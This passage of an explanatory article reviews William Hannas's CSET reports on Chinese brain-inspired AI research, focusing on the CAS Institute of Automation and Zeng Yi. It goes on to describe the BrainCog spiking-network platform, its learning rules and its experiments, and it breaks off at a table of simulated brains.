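# William Hannas's reports on brain-inspired AI at China's Institute of Automation, and the work of Zeng Yi

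## Hannas, Zeng Yi and the idea of brain-inspired AI

Brain-inspired AI is artificial intelligence whose design draws on how brains work. The label covers projects ranging from ordinary neural networks, which borrow little more than the idea of connected cells, to computer simulations that try to capture in equations what real neurons do. Researchers in many countries work on the subject, and the Chinese state has explicitly backed it since 2016. Some of the Chinese scientists involved think it may someday lead to AI with broad, human-like abilities.

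William Hannas, lead analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, has followed China's AI research in a series of reports since 2020, most with his colleague Huey-Meei Chang. Hannas and Chang argue that China is pursuing general AI partly by modelling the brain. They refer repeatedly to the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), in Beijing, and to Zeng Yi, who made his career there in brain-inspired AI and now speaks often in public about the dangers of AI.

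### Hannas and his sources

Hannas came to AI from languages and intelligence work. According to his CSET staff biography, *William Hannas*, he began on submarines and as a cryptanalyst of foreign ciphers. He earned a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics, and taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown while monitoring Asian-language publications for the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. He was a member of the CIA's Senior Intelligence Service, as an "executive expert for advanced technical projects". He had long been interested in how China acquires technology before he turned to AI. He was the main author of *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013) and co-edited *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* (2021), among other books.

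Hannas uses open-source analysis, the study of a country or organisation from public material. For the first report, *China AI-Brain Research* (2020), Hannas, Chang and colleagues read Chinese and English technical papers, government plans, institute websites and statements by leading scientists, and surveyed people working in the field. A 2023 CSET report, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, describes the procedure in eight steps. The analysts drew up search terms in both languages for a dozen topics, such as memory, embodiment and reasoning, and used them to search journal databases and the internet. They kept the papers that experts judged relevant and searched again using names and keywords from those papers. Next, they matched up authors and institutions, assessed the content, identified the key players and drew conclusions about where the field was heading. The first searches produced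 about 500 documents from 2018 to 2022, and the final collection held 850.

This method has the great merit of using what Chinese scientists write for one another, which few Western analysts read. But the analysts were looking for advanced work and excluded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, face recognition and similar topics, so the 850 do not represent Chinese AI research as a whole, as CSET acknowledges. Such a collection can show that scientists in China are working on a problem, but not what share of the country's effort goes into it.

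Plans and institute websites have a different weakness, because organisations use them to advertise. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists some 30 organisations, with "declarations of intent" as one of the criteria for inclusion. The 2023 study was the right next step, since it was partly an attempt to check such declarations against published research.

Hannas also wants the US government to monitor foreign science better. The 2020 report ends by calling for a central body of open-source specialists within the government, and in 2023 he told House lawmakers that American monitoring efforts were "frankly pathetic" (The Washington Times, 2023). Evidence that China is doing important work unobserved supports his case for this body. Readers can allow for this, and they can check his claims because his sources are public.

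### The Institute of Automation and Zeng's posts

The Institute of Automation was founded in 1956 but opened its Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence only in 2015, with groups for cognitive brain modelling, brain-inspired information processing and neuro-robotics. The center also houses the Brainnetome Center, whose project in connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons or brain regions, began in 2013. Tsinghua University opened a center for brain-inspired computing in 2014, and Fudan University opened an institute in 2015. Hannas and colleagues emphasize that all three openings came before China's dedicated AI research centers, which they say appeared only from 2017.

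That contrast depends on what counts as an AI center. A page earlier, Hannas and colleagues describe a Shanghai Jiaotong University laboratory that has operated since 2002 and whose subjects include machine learning and computer vision. The safer reading is that Chinese brain research already had institutions and funding when AI became a national priority under its own name.

Zeng is the family name, and in English he publishes as Yi Zeng. Another AI safety researcher with the same name has worked in the United States. His group's website has two undated pages about him. The one that appears to be older, BrainCog's *Yi Zeng*, lists him as deputy director of the Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence, as CSET also did in 2023. It also lists him as principal investigator at the academy's Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology in Shanghai, founding director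 of an AI ethics center at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other BrainCog page lists him as director of CASIA's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab and founding director of an ethics and governance center within CASIA.

By April 2025, Zeng's most prominent titles were in AI safety. Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) describes him as a CASIA professor, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and founding director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. (Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI that is more capable than people in line with human interests.) According to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, CASIA leads that laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University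 as partners. Hannas watches CASIA for its brain-inspired research, but the institute also works on AI safety, and for a time Zeng held senior posts in both areas.

The same Singapore biography also lists Zeng's seat on China's national governance committee for next-generation AI, and his expert roles with the UN's advisory body on AI, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. *Zeng Yi*, an undated speaker's page from the Paris Peace Forum, adds a briefing he gave to the UN Security Council.

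His main university post has since changed. Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*, a lecture notice from November 2025, still listed him at CASIA. In February 2026 *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Zeng as its last author, listed him at both CASIA's BrainCog Lab and the Beijing safety institute. By 4 July 2026 he was Wu Yuzhang Chair Professor at the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence of Renmin University, and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a news report from the site known in English as Guancha. In November World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also listed him, as a contributor, at the Gaoling School. He probably moved in the first half of 2026, and he may have kept some tie to CASIA. The three CSET reports came out well before this,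 when he was clearly based at CASIA.

### Three levels of brain-inspired AI

The term "brain-inspired" is so loose that almost any claim about it can be made true. In 2020, Hannas and colleagues addressed this by distinguishing three levels.

At the lowest level, all AI is brain-inspired by default, because brains were the only model of intelligence available to copy. An ordinary neural network qualifies, since its layers and connection weights are roughly analogous to features of the brain.

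In what they call "weak" brain-inspired AI, designers use the brain as a metaphor and try to reproduce a cognitive skill, such as intuitive reasoning, recall by association, or telling an object from its background. A vision program that learns to pick out objects belongs here if its designers point to its likeness to human sight but do not care whether it works the way the brain does.

Researchers in "strong" brain-inspired AI try to write accurate mathematical descriptions of the neural processes behind a behaviour, then run them on a computer to reproduce the behaviour. The 2020 report gives an example from the United States, where Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine hoped to extract the basic algorithms of circuits in the cortex and build a new generation of artificial networks on them. Hannas and colleagues name the strong level as their main concern.

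The case for the strong version starts from the brain's efficiency and versatility. A human brain runs on about 25 watts and handles many kinds of task, whereas the neural networks of 2020 needed many examples, mastered one task at a time and tended to lose old skills when they learned new ones. Standard networks may fall short because they leave out important features of the brain's biology. One is the timing of the brief pulses, or spikes, that real neurons send. A spiking neural network imitates these, while a standard network passes along continuous values. Other features include chemical signals that affect the whole system and extensive feedback between neurons. An expert whom Hannas and colleagues quote says that a neuron receives only 5 to 10 percent of its input from the preceding layer, compared with almost 100 percent in an artificial network. Hannas and colleagues expected researchers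 to reproduce such features piecemeal and slowly.

They mistakenly describe the "integrate-and-fire" neuron as the model behind most machine learning. It is a simple kind of spiking neuron, which adds up its input until the total crosses a threshold, emits a pulse and starts again. This matters when applying their scheme, because a network can use spikes and still simplify nearly everything else about neurons, so spikes alone do not make a system "strong".

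In a footnote, Hannas and colleagues warn against confusing strong brain-inspired AI with "strong AI", an older name for AI equal to a human. A faithful simulation of a small piece of cortex would be strong in their sense but might be able to do very little. Some researchers believe that strong brain-inspired AI is a precondition for human-level AI, but that is a hypothesis about how to get there, not part of the definition.

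Later reports changed the boundary. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues kept the three levels but renamed them inspiration by design, de facto and by default. The 2023 study included de facto work, so machine-learning research aimed at a cognitive skill could be counted even if it involved no neuroscience. CSET is open about this decision, but it means that the 2023 totals cover a much broader field than the brain modelling that the 2020 report had singled out.

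### "General AI" and "AGI"

The usual name for the goal of this work is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Most definitions describe an AGI as able to learn any intellectual task that a human can. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues rejected the term. They thought the comparison with humans brought in matters such as emotion, consciousness and morality, which a capable machine may not need. They also thought it could lead observers to overlook research in countries less attached to the human model. They preferred "general AI", meaning broadly capable AI that functions autonomously in new circumstances. Such a system might be less able than a person, equally able, or better in some fields and worse in others.

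Part of their argument is about the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, 通用人工智能, which combines 通用 ("general"), 人工 ("artificial") and 智能 ("intelligence"). "General" comes first and qualifies "artificial intelligence" as a whole. In the English phrase it sits next to "intelligence", and so calls to mind the general intelligence that psychologists try to measure in people. A Chinese version in the English order exists, but Hannas and colleagues found it far less common.

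Word order is weak evidence of what anyone means by the term. The paper concedes that China may have arrived at the phrase "without thinking about it", and 通用人工智能 is also the accepted translation of AGI. Its better evidence is that, in the hundreds of Chinese documents examined, the term fitted a general search for more capable AI. Even so, it is easy to find Chinese writing that measures AI against human intelligence. Pu Muming, the neuroscientist who directs the academy's Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai, has written of next-generation AI with "human-like intelligence", in a passage that Hannas and Chang had themselves quoted in 2020. The Chinese term allows a broader reading, but whether an author meant it has to be checked in each case.

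The 2022 report said it would use "AGI" only where unavoidable, but a year later CSET used the term freely. The 2023 report opens by treating "AGI" as another name for broadly capable AI, then refers to "AGI precursor technologies" and ranks institutions by their "AGI publications". If the 2022 definition still holds, a statement in the 2023 report that China is working toward AGI claims less than most readers will assume. It is also easier to support, because by CSET's own account there are no metrics for progress toward advanced AI and no clear line where it begins.

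### The state plans of 2016 and 2017

The Chinese government added brain-inspired research to its plans slightly before it added AI. In March 2016 it approved the China Brain Project, a 15-year programme. Chinese planners describe its structure as "one body, two wings", where the body is the study of how the brain produces cognition and the wings are brain disease and brain-inspired technology. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a five-year science plan that listed brain science and brain-inspired research among its major projects. The plan mentioned AI, but not as a major project. AI got its own entry that November in a plan for emerging industries.

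Hannas and his colleagues treat the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 as the document that still defines Chinese AI policy. The plan aimed to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and lead the world by 2030. It also called for a "first-mover advantage". Hannas and his colleagues infer that this means a lead that could keep growing, on the assumption that AI will help to build better AI, but the phrase could equally well mean an ordinary head start.

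Brain-inspired computing is one of the plan's eight priorities in basic theory, including research on brain-like perception, learning, memory and control. A second priority, "hybrid enhanced intelligence", covers combining human and machine abilities, including collaboration between brains and computers. Two priorities out of eight is a substantial share for a field that was then a minority interest among AI researchers, though brain-inspired AI was still only one of several approaches the state backed in 2017. In 2020 Hannas and colleagues also counted 27 uses of the character for "brain" in the text, but this is weak evidence of the plan's emphasis. The amount of funding that followed is unknown. Hannas and colleagues tried to work out what China's main science foundation spends on research joining AI and the brain, and concluded that the available data did not allow it.

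## What the CSET reports say about the institute and Zeng

Hannas and his colleagues could not measure the spending, so they looked at what Chinese scientists said they were trying to build, and later at what those scientists published. Many of these statements and publications came from scientists at the Institute of Automation.

### The 2016 paper and the first report

In 2020 Hannas and colleagues reviewed twelve documents to establish the aims of Chinese research on AI and the brain. The first was *Retrospect and Outlook of Brain-inspired Intelligence Research*, a January 2016 article by Zeng and two senior CASIA colleagues, Liu Chenglin and Tan Tieniu. The three surveyed work around the world and concluded that brain-inspired AI was the future of AI. Their four near-term goals were for systems to recognise the meaning of what they perceive, learn continuously and autonomously, process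 big data efficiently, and handle language as the brain does. They wrote that machines built on these principles should eventually "reach and go beyond human-level intelligence".

This is good evidence of ambition, because the authors were writing in Chinese for other specialists a year and a half before the 2017 plan, so they were not echoing it. It is weaker evidence of a distinctive programme, because people who review a young field tend to promise a lot for it, and most AI researchers in 2016 could have accepted the four goals. Hannas and colleagues remark that brain-inspired and mainstream AI share many goals and differ mainly in how closely they follow the workings of neurons.

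CASIA scientists contributed to four of the six papers from 2016 that the 2020 report treats as the core statements of China's approach. Five of the 20 people on the report's list of leading researchers are also CASIA scientists: Zeng, Liu, Tan, the institute's director Xu Bo, and Jiang Tianzi, who ran the Brainnetome Center. Hannas and his co-authors chose the 20 based on their posts, their publications and expert opinion, and offered the list as a starting point for outreach.

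Even so, Hannas and colleagues thought China was unlikely to achieve AGI soon. The project was in its infancy, and they found no sign in the literature of a breakthrough in any key area. They were less confident in ruling out troubling developments over ten years or more.

Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist and co-author, wrote in an expert appraisal that the "more provincial institutes" were happy to take the extra funding in 2016 and carry on with the research they were already doing. She contrasted them with a core of genuinely interested scientists, many of whom led the new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. CASIA fits the second description better. Wang also noted that in April 2020 CASIA ranked in the top ten, alongside Princeton and MIT, in an international contest to reconstruct the wiring of neurons from microscope images. This measured result is better evidence than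 a mission statement, although it shows skill at using AI to map brains rather than at designing brain-inspired AI.

Her remark is also a reason to be careful with the publication counts. Hannas and colleagues found 58 Chinese-language papers on brain-inspired AI in 2015, 102 in 2016 and 80 in 2017, and took the overall rise as a sign of an accelerated national effort. But they searched for terms such as "brain-inspired computing", so the count would also rise if some institutes gave existing work a fashionable new label.

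### One institute on several routes

By 2022 Hannas was arguing more broadly that nobody knows how general AI will come about, so an observer who watches only one approach may miss it. He and his colleagues therefore followed three routes in China: mainstream machine learning, which uses large models and a lot of computing power; brain-inspired AI, including connectomics; and brain-computer interfaces, which carry signals between a brain and a computer and might extend human thinking instead of replacing it.

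They listed ten organisations for each route. CASIA is the only institute with two entries, one under mainstream AI and one under brain-computer interfaces. It is missing from the box of brain-inspired institutes, so the boxes alone give a misleading picture of it. The omission seems to be a matter of classification, since the mainstream entry describes CASIA as straddling traditional and brain-inspired research. That entry also says Zeng runs the Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence, where the 2020 report had named him deputy director. The brain-inspired box does include the academy's Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, an umbrella organisation that CASIA helps to support.

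The evidence on brain-computer interfaces is fairly thin. CASIA's Yu Shan hoped they would eventually enhance and expand the brain's functions, and the institute had built a robot that could implant flexible electrodes in the cortex of animals. CASIA was doing much more on the mainstream route. In July 2021 it announced Zidong Taichu, a model that handles images, text and audio together. The model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training, and was built on Huawei's Ascend platform. Wang Jinqiao, a CASIA researcher, credited OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with opening the way from specialised to general AI. According to Hannas and colleagues, GPT-3 inspired Zidong Taichu.

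CASIA's most concrete attempt at general AI in the 2022 report followed an American example and drew little on neuroscience. On the three-level scale from 2020, a model of this kind is brain-inspired only in the weakest senses. The project supports Hannas's argument that China is trying several routes, and shows that a CASIA project is not necessarily brain-inspired.

The computing power for Zidong Taichu came from Wuhan, an inland city about 700 miles from Beijing. In May 2021, CASIA, Huawei and the city's East Lake high-tech zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". Hannas and colleagues say their own monitoring failed, since they learned of the platform late and had overlooked earlier signs. One sign was that a school at Wuhan University ranked second in China for AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020. Another was a brain-mapping grant of over $10 million to a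 Wuhan scientist, when the average grant for AI-brain projects was below $120,000. They had set that grant aside as an outlier.

They deserve credit for admitting this, but the evidence does not all support the same conclusion. A brain-mapping grant, a prolific school of information management and a computing centre for large models may have little in common except being in the same city. The platform's name reflects what its sponsors wanted, but in 2022 it consisted of a computing centre and one large model.

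The report also collects statements by Chinese experts to show that the country's scientists welcome general AI. Xu Bo calls it a long-standing dream of the technology world, and Tan Tieniu calls the leap from narrow to general AI an inevitable trend. The last statement is from Zeng, whom Hannas and colleagues introduce as a prominent safety advocate who might be expected to oppose general AI but "is on record backing it". Zeng argues in the statement, which appeared in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* in January 2019, that narrow AI carries risks too, because it will meet situations its designers did not foresee. He says a certain general ability may make a system more robust and adaptable.

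That modest claim counts as support for general AI under the broad 2022 definition. But many readers will take "backing" general AI to mean trying to build machines that match or surpass people, and the claim does not commit Zeng to that. The 2016 paper is much better evidence of such a commitment.

### What 850 papers can show

Of the 850 papers collected for the 2023 study, 152 listed a CASIA affiliation, compared with 153 for Peking University and 139 for Tsinghua. Zhejiang University, the next-highest institution outside the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had 61. Zeng was one of ten authors with seven or more papers. Four of the others also worked at CASIA: Xu Bo, Wang Feiyue, Zhang Tielin and Zhang Zhaoxiang.

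The significance of these figures depends on how the analysts found the papers. CSET scored the results of its first keyword searches, giving a paper two points if the study's expert thought it significant and one point each for a highly ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. For papers with at least three points, about a third of the total, the analysts looked for other work by the same authors. They then searched for top AI scientists identified in CSET's earlier research, studies featured on institutes' websites, and papers in particular journals and conferences.

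Several of these steps favoured CASIA. Its scientists were prominent in the earlier reports, so the analysts searched for them by name. CASIA itself publishes two of the journals, the *International Journal of Automation and Computing* and its successor *Machine Intelligence Research*. The analysts also recorded only three or four authors for each paper, usually including the last, who is often the head of the laboratory. That helps senior figures such as Xu and Zeng accumulate papers.

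CSET found that the ten most frequent authors had all appeared in its earlier research, and took this as further support for China's claim to be working toward AGI. This is weak confirmation, because a search that includes known names will tend to return them. The same goes for the finding that 17 of the 20 organisations from the 2022 report reappeared, averaging 25 papers each against about four for all Chinese institutions. Large, well-known institutes also publish more on almost every subject.

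The study shows that CASIA scientists who talked about general AI were also publishing on relevant problems. Hannas's argument would have been weaker if they had not been. But the study cannot rank CASIA fairly against institutes whose staff the analysts had never heard of.

CSET attributes 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection, to five Beijing institutions: Peking and Tsinghua universities, CASIA, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. But 587 is the sum of the five institutions' totals, and many scientists have two affiliations, so a paper by someone at both CASIA and the academy's university could be counted twice. Beijing probably does lead, but by less than the 70 percent figure suggests.

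The bigger problem is how CSET gets from the papers to its conclusion. It chose topics such as memory, planning and learning from a few examples because AGI would need them. But a better memory would also help a warehouse robot, whose designer may have no interest in AGI. Only 61 papers discussed AGI without tackling a particular skill or problem, and these are the most direct evidence of interest in AGI itself. The analysts also didn't run the same search for another country. American papers from the same years would probably cover all these topics too, in which case the study shows China working on the same problems as everyone else.

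CSET notes that countries do not publish all their strategic research. Its analysts could not read Chinese theses, many of which had titles that suggested they were relevant, and did not have time to follow up every bibliography. These gaps would make the real effort larger than the collection. CSET also concedes that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert's decisions about which papers to include, and that modelling human cognition may not be the quickest or likeliest path to AGI. These last two concessions matter most, because choosing the papers required a view of what leads to general AI.

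### Zeng among the critics of language models

By 2025 brain-inspired AI had a strong competitor in the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns from enormous amounts of text by predicting the next word. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argued that Western companies had bet nearly everything on these systems, while China was funding both them and alternatives it could fall back on if language models stalled. They again avoided the term "AGI", but now defined general AI as matching or exceeding most human cognitive skills, a far more demanding standard than the one they used in 2022.

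The report describes Zeng as the builder of a general AI platform based on spiking neural networks. It quotes him as saying that his team "firmly believes" AI will be truly meaningful and beneficial to humans only if it mirrors the structure and mechanisms of the brain and the laws of natural evolution. This is his clearest commitment to the brain-inspired route in the CSET reports, but it concerns what kind of AI is worth having and does not mention language models.

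Xu Bo, the head of Zeng's own institute, took a milder position. Hannas and colleagues report that Xu and the neuroscientist Pu Muming thought a body and an environment to interact with would help language models progress toward general AI, and that learning rules closer to biology might improve on the standard training method. Only Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, rejected the mainstream approach outright, saying that making existing large models bigger could not achieve general AI.

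The published research in the report is just as mixed. Hannas and colleagues found 78 papers by searching, kept 63, and picked out 24 as examples of Chinese work on the failings of language models. Zeng is an author of two, one on evolving the circuits of spiking networks and one on a spiking network that models what other agents are thinking. Xu is an author of a third, on stopping networks from forgetting old skills. But about half of the 24 titles are about language models, and several of those papers are on better ways to adapt or tune them, so the researchers have not necessarily given up on language models.

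Government documents show a similar balance. In May 2023 the Beijing authorities issued a plan whose section on large models and other general AI had five items. Four were about large models, and the fifth called for exploring new paths, including brain-inspired AI and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the world. Hannas and colleagues are right that China has kept other routes open, but on this evidence they were secondary to large models.

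### Wuhan four years on

In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) examined Wuhan, which they had previously overlooked. CASIA now led a research institute there, Wuhan AI Research, which was directed by Wang Jinqiao and planned to have a staff of 200. Zidong Taichu had reached version 3.0, still with a claimed 100 billion parameters. The computing centre that hosts it had quadrupled its capacity by September 2024 and was reportedly serving 300 companies.

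A second group, led by Peking University with Zhu as chief scientist, was building a "large-scale social simulator" in the same zone. It is a virtual society of artificial agents, fed with data about real people and public services, which officials could use to monitor the population and test policies. Hannas and colleagues see the two efforts as halves of one plan, in which AI spreads through the city's industry and daily life and becomes more general by learning from them. The two groups shared a forum in October 2024, but the simulator belongs to Zhu's group, not to CASIA.

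Hannas and colleagues distinguish CASIA's half from Western large models by relying on the stated mission of its Zidong Taichu centre, which is to build "evolvable" AI for "open and complex environments". These two phrases from a website are weak evidence, because it is ordinary for a company to install a large model in hundreds of businesses and improve it with what it learns there. They also call the presence of two brain-science centres in the same zone "perhaps significant", but high-tech zones are meant to put unrelated laboratories near one another.

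In 2020 Hannas and colleagues found nothing in their data to provoke an AI race. Five years later they took the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes language models, as confirmation that China and the United States were in a race to AGI.

### Is a separate route still needed?

The technical case in *Chinese Critiques* is largely about language models' ability to reason. Hannas and colleagues argued that the models have no core "reasoning engine", and that tricks such as having a model work through a problem step by step improve the results without fixing the defect. They saw no theoretical basis for hoping that reasoning would emerge as models got better at predicting the next word.

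Language models have since become much better at reasoning, in part because those step-by-step methods were developed further. This seriously weakens the case for a separate brain-inspired route. Critics can still argue that the models lack a reasoning engine, but that matters much less if the models can reason. Other complaints have held up better. Language models still make things up, use a great deal of energy, and don't learn from experience as easily as people do. Those are good reasons to borrow ideas from the brain, as Xu proposed, but not to think that general AI must be built on a model of it.

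Two of the report's comparisons are also less helpful than they look. Hannas and colleagues point to AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, as a triumph of brain-inspired AI because it combined deep learning with learning from rewards. By that standard, language models are brain-inspired too, since they are deep neural networks. Hannas and colleagues also note that state support made China dominant in solar panels, but solar panels already worked when China set out to make them cheaply, whereas a brain-inspired general AI would first have to be invented.

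None of this contradicts Hannas's factual claim that China supports several routes to general AI at once, and CASIA is a good example. Zeng's laboratory was working on spiking networks while Wang's team was installing a large model in the factories and offices of Wuhan. But his prediction that this variety may give China an advantage in reaching general AI first has become much harder to believe, because the Chinese success that most alarmed Hannas and his colleagues came by the same route as the American ones.

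## BrainCog and what it shows about the aim of general AI

The general AI platform that Hannas and colleagues attributed to Zeng in 2025 is BrainCog, short for Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Engine. Their report names it only in two web addresses in an endnote and does not describe what the software can do. In 2020, two years before BrainCog's release, Hannas and colleagues had said only that Zeng worked on computational models of the brain and their uses in AI. The two reports describe what Zeng wants to build but not how much progress he has made.

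Zeng's group started the project in 2013 and released it as open-source software in July 2022. OpenI, a Chinese code-sharing site, hosts it under its Chinese name, 智脉. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *BrainCog*, present it as a set of components that researchers can use to build their own spiking networks. It runs on PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library. In their view, existing simulators such as NEST reproduced networks of biological neurons but could not handle difficult AI tasks, while SpikingJelly trained spiking networks to perform well but took little else from the brain.

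BrainCog therefore has an AI half, for networks that perform tasks, and a simulation half, for models of real brains. Both halves use the same neurons and learning rules, but the networks need to be tested on how well they do their tasks and the simulations on how well they match the biology.

### Neurons, learning rules and brain areas

BrainCog offers five main neuron models. The simplest just adds up its input until it fires. The most detailed, the Hodgkin-Huxley model, tracks the sodium and potassium ions that flow through a neuron's membrane. Most of the AI networks use a simple model called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage rises with input and drains away without it. In steps of time, the rule is:

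V(t+1) = V(t) + (I − V(t))/τ

Here V is the neuron's voltage, I is its input, and τ is a time constant that sets how slowly the voltage responds. Suppose τ is 2, the threshold for firing is 1, and V starts at 0. At each step the voltage moves halfway toward the input. A steady input of 1.5 gives 0.75 and then 1.125, so the neuron fires on the second step and resets. An input of 1.2 takes three steps (0.6, 0.9, 1.05). An input of 0.8 gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the voltage then approaches 0.8 without reaching the threshold.

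Stronger inputs produce more frequent spikes, and weak inputs produce none. The main reason to expect spiking networks to save energy is that a suitable chip only needs to compute when a spike arrives.

A network learns by changing the strength of its connections. BrainCog's main biological rule for this is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the change depends on which of two connected neurons fired first. Let Δt be the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's spike. The change is then:

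- A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sender fired first (Δt > 0)
- −A₋ × e^(Δt/τ₋) if the receiver fired first (Δt < 0)

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how fast the effect fades as the gap grows. If τ₊ is 20 milliseconds, a sender that fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver strengthens the connection by 61 percent of the maximum. A gap of 40 milliseconds gives 14 percent. The idea is that a neuron that fires just before another may have helped cause the second spike, while one that fires just afterwards cannot have.

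The rule is local, since the change to each connection depends only on the two neurons it joins. As a result, the rule doesn't use any information about whether the network's answer was right. One of BrainCog's remedies is to keep a fading record of recent timing-based changes and apply them only when a reward arrives, much as dopamine seems to work in the brain.

Another option is to use backpropagation, the standard training method in deep learning, which works backwards from the error in the output to correct every connection. It needs smooth curves, but a spike is all or nothing, so programmers substitute a smooth curve when they calculate the corrections. A third option is to train an ordinary network and convert it into a spiking one. Zeng and colleagues concede that the other methods use a lot of memory and do worse than ordinary networks on large, complex problems, so they include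 conversion too.

The group built models of brain areas from these parts. The model of the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, has excitatory and inhibitory connections arranged so that one possible action is selected and the rest are suppressed. The model of the prefrontal cortex has six layers and 16 types of neuron, in proportions taken from biological experiments. Researchers can combine the modeled areas to perform a function. Zeng and colleagues sort these functions into five groups: perception and learning, decision making, motor control, knowledge and reasoning, and social cognition.

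### Digits and Flappy Bird

One perception experiment tested learning from few examples, which Hannas and colleagues had named in 2020 as a weakness of ordinary networks. Zeng and colleagues trained a spiking network with the timing rule on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compared it with an ordinary network of similar structure. With 10 training images, the spiking network recognised 51.45 percent of the digits and the ordinary one 47.12 percent. With 200 images, the scores were 81.45 and 79.77 percent.

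The spiking network was ahead at all four sizes they tried, but its lead shrank from 4.3 points to 1.7 as the number of images increased. They give only one score for each condition, although with 10 images the result must depend a lot on which 10 they used. MNIST is also one of the easiest tests in machine vision. The timing rule reached 97.9 percent on it in the group's main test, while another of their spiking networks, trained by the less biological method of backpropagation, reached 99.58 percent.

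The backpropagation network scored 92.33 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, compared with 89.49 percent for a simpler spiking version. Zeng and colleagues calculate that the backpropagation network used about a twenty-seventh of the energy of an ordinary network. If chips can achieve that saving in practice, it is a good reason to be interested in spiking networks, whether or not they lead to general AI.

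For decision making, the group built a network that plays Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. The network models a loop from the prefrontal cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus to an area that prepares movements, and it learns from rewards. Zeng and colleagues report that it played about as well as a person and got through the pipes on the first try, but they give no human scores.

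They ran the game with the leaky neuron and with a simplified Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, and the two did about equally well, so the extra biological detail gave no advantage in this game. When they removed the sodium channels from the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the network could no longer learn the game, because without those channels the neuron's voltage drains away and it can barely fire. This doesn't show that learning the game requires biological detail, since the leaky neuron has no ion channels at all.

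The group has used the same kind of network to fly drones through doors and windows and around obstacles. But for each new task, the user must first divide the possible situations and actions into categories. In effect, a person does much of the work of understanding the problem, which a general AI would have to do itself.

### Robots at the mirror and agents in danger

The social experiments are more unusual. Psychologists typically test whether an animal can recognise itself by putting a mark on its body that it can see only in a mirror, and watching whether it touches the mark. Zeng's group had three identical robots move their arms at random in front of a mirror, and each robot had to pick out its own reflection.

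In training, a model of the inferior parietal lobule, a brain area that links movement and vision, used the timing rule to associate the angle of the robot's arm with the angle its camera detected. In the test, the robot predicted how its next movement would look. When the prediction matched one of the moving images, a model of another brain area, the insula, became active, and the robot identified that image as its own.

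Zeng and colleagues report that the robots passed, but give no success rate. The test is narrower than the one for animals. The robots moved differently from one another, so a program could pass by finding the image that best matched its own motor commands, without any wider notion of a self. The designers had built in the comparison that an animal has to discover. The experiment is a neat model of how a body might tell its own movements from others', but it is far too limited to support Zeng and colleagues' description of it as the start of their work on consciousness.

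The other experiment tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Three agents moved around a simulated space where corners could block their view and cause collisions. The green agent watched the others in two environments and then had to help them in a third, slightly different one.

The green agent first used a map to calculate what another agent could see from its position, and set aside what only the green agent could see. A small spiking network, rewarded for correct answers, then predicted the other agent's next move, and a second network labelled the outcome safe or unsafe. The green agent could help others avoid danger only when it had this ability. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the difference with examples but again give no success rates.

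The comparison between the two versions suggests that the ability to take another's perspective made the difference. But the agent already knew the layout of its world, and the new environment was close to the old ones. The experiment also tests only the prediction of harm, which is just one part of empathy. Zeng and colleagues describe no module that gives the agent a reason to care about the others, and a system could use the same predictions to cause a collision. That gap matters for Zeng's later argument that a sense of self and empathy would make AI safer.

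### Simulated brains

The simulation half ranges from small circuits to whole brains. In one model, based on the fruit fly, a network learned that an upright green T was safe and an inverted blue T was dangerous. It then had to choose between an inverted green T and an upright blue one. A version with the fly's dopamine and inhibitory circuits chose decisively once one cue was slightly stronger, as real flies do, while a simpler version wavered. In another model, the group replaced the rodent neurons in a simulated piece of prefrontal cortex with human ones, without changing the wiring, and the network got better at holding an image in memory.

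Both models say something about how brains work. It is harder to know what to make of the whole-brain simulations:

| Simulated brain | Areas | Neurons | Share of a real brain, by the group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 213 | about 80,600 | not given |
| Macaque | 383 | 1.21 billion | one fifth |
| Human | 246 | 0.86 billion | one hundredth |

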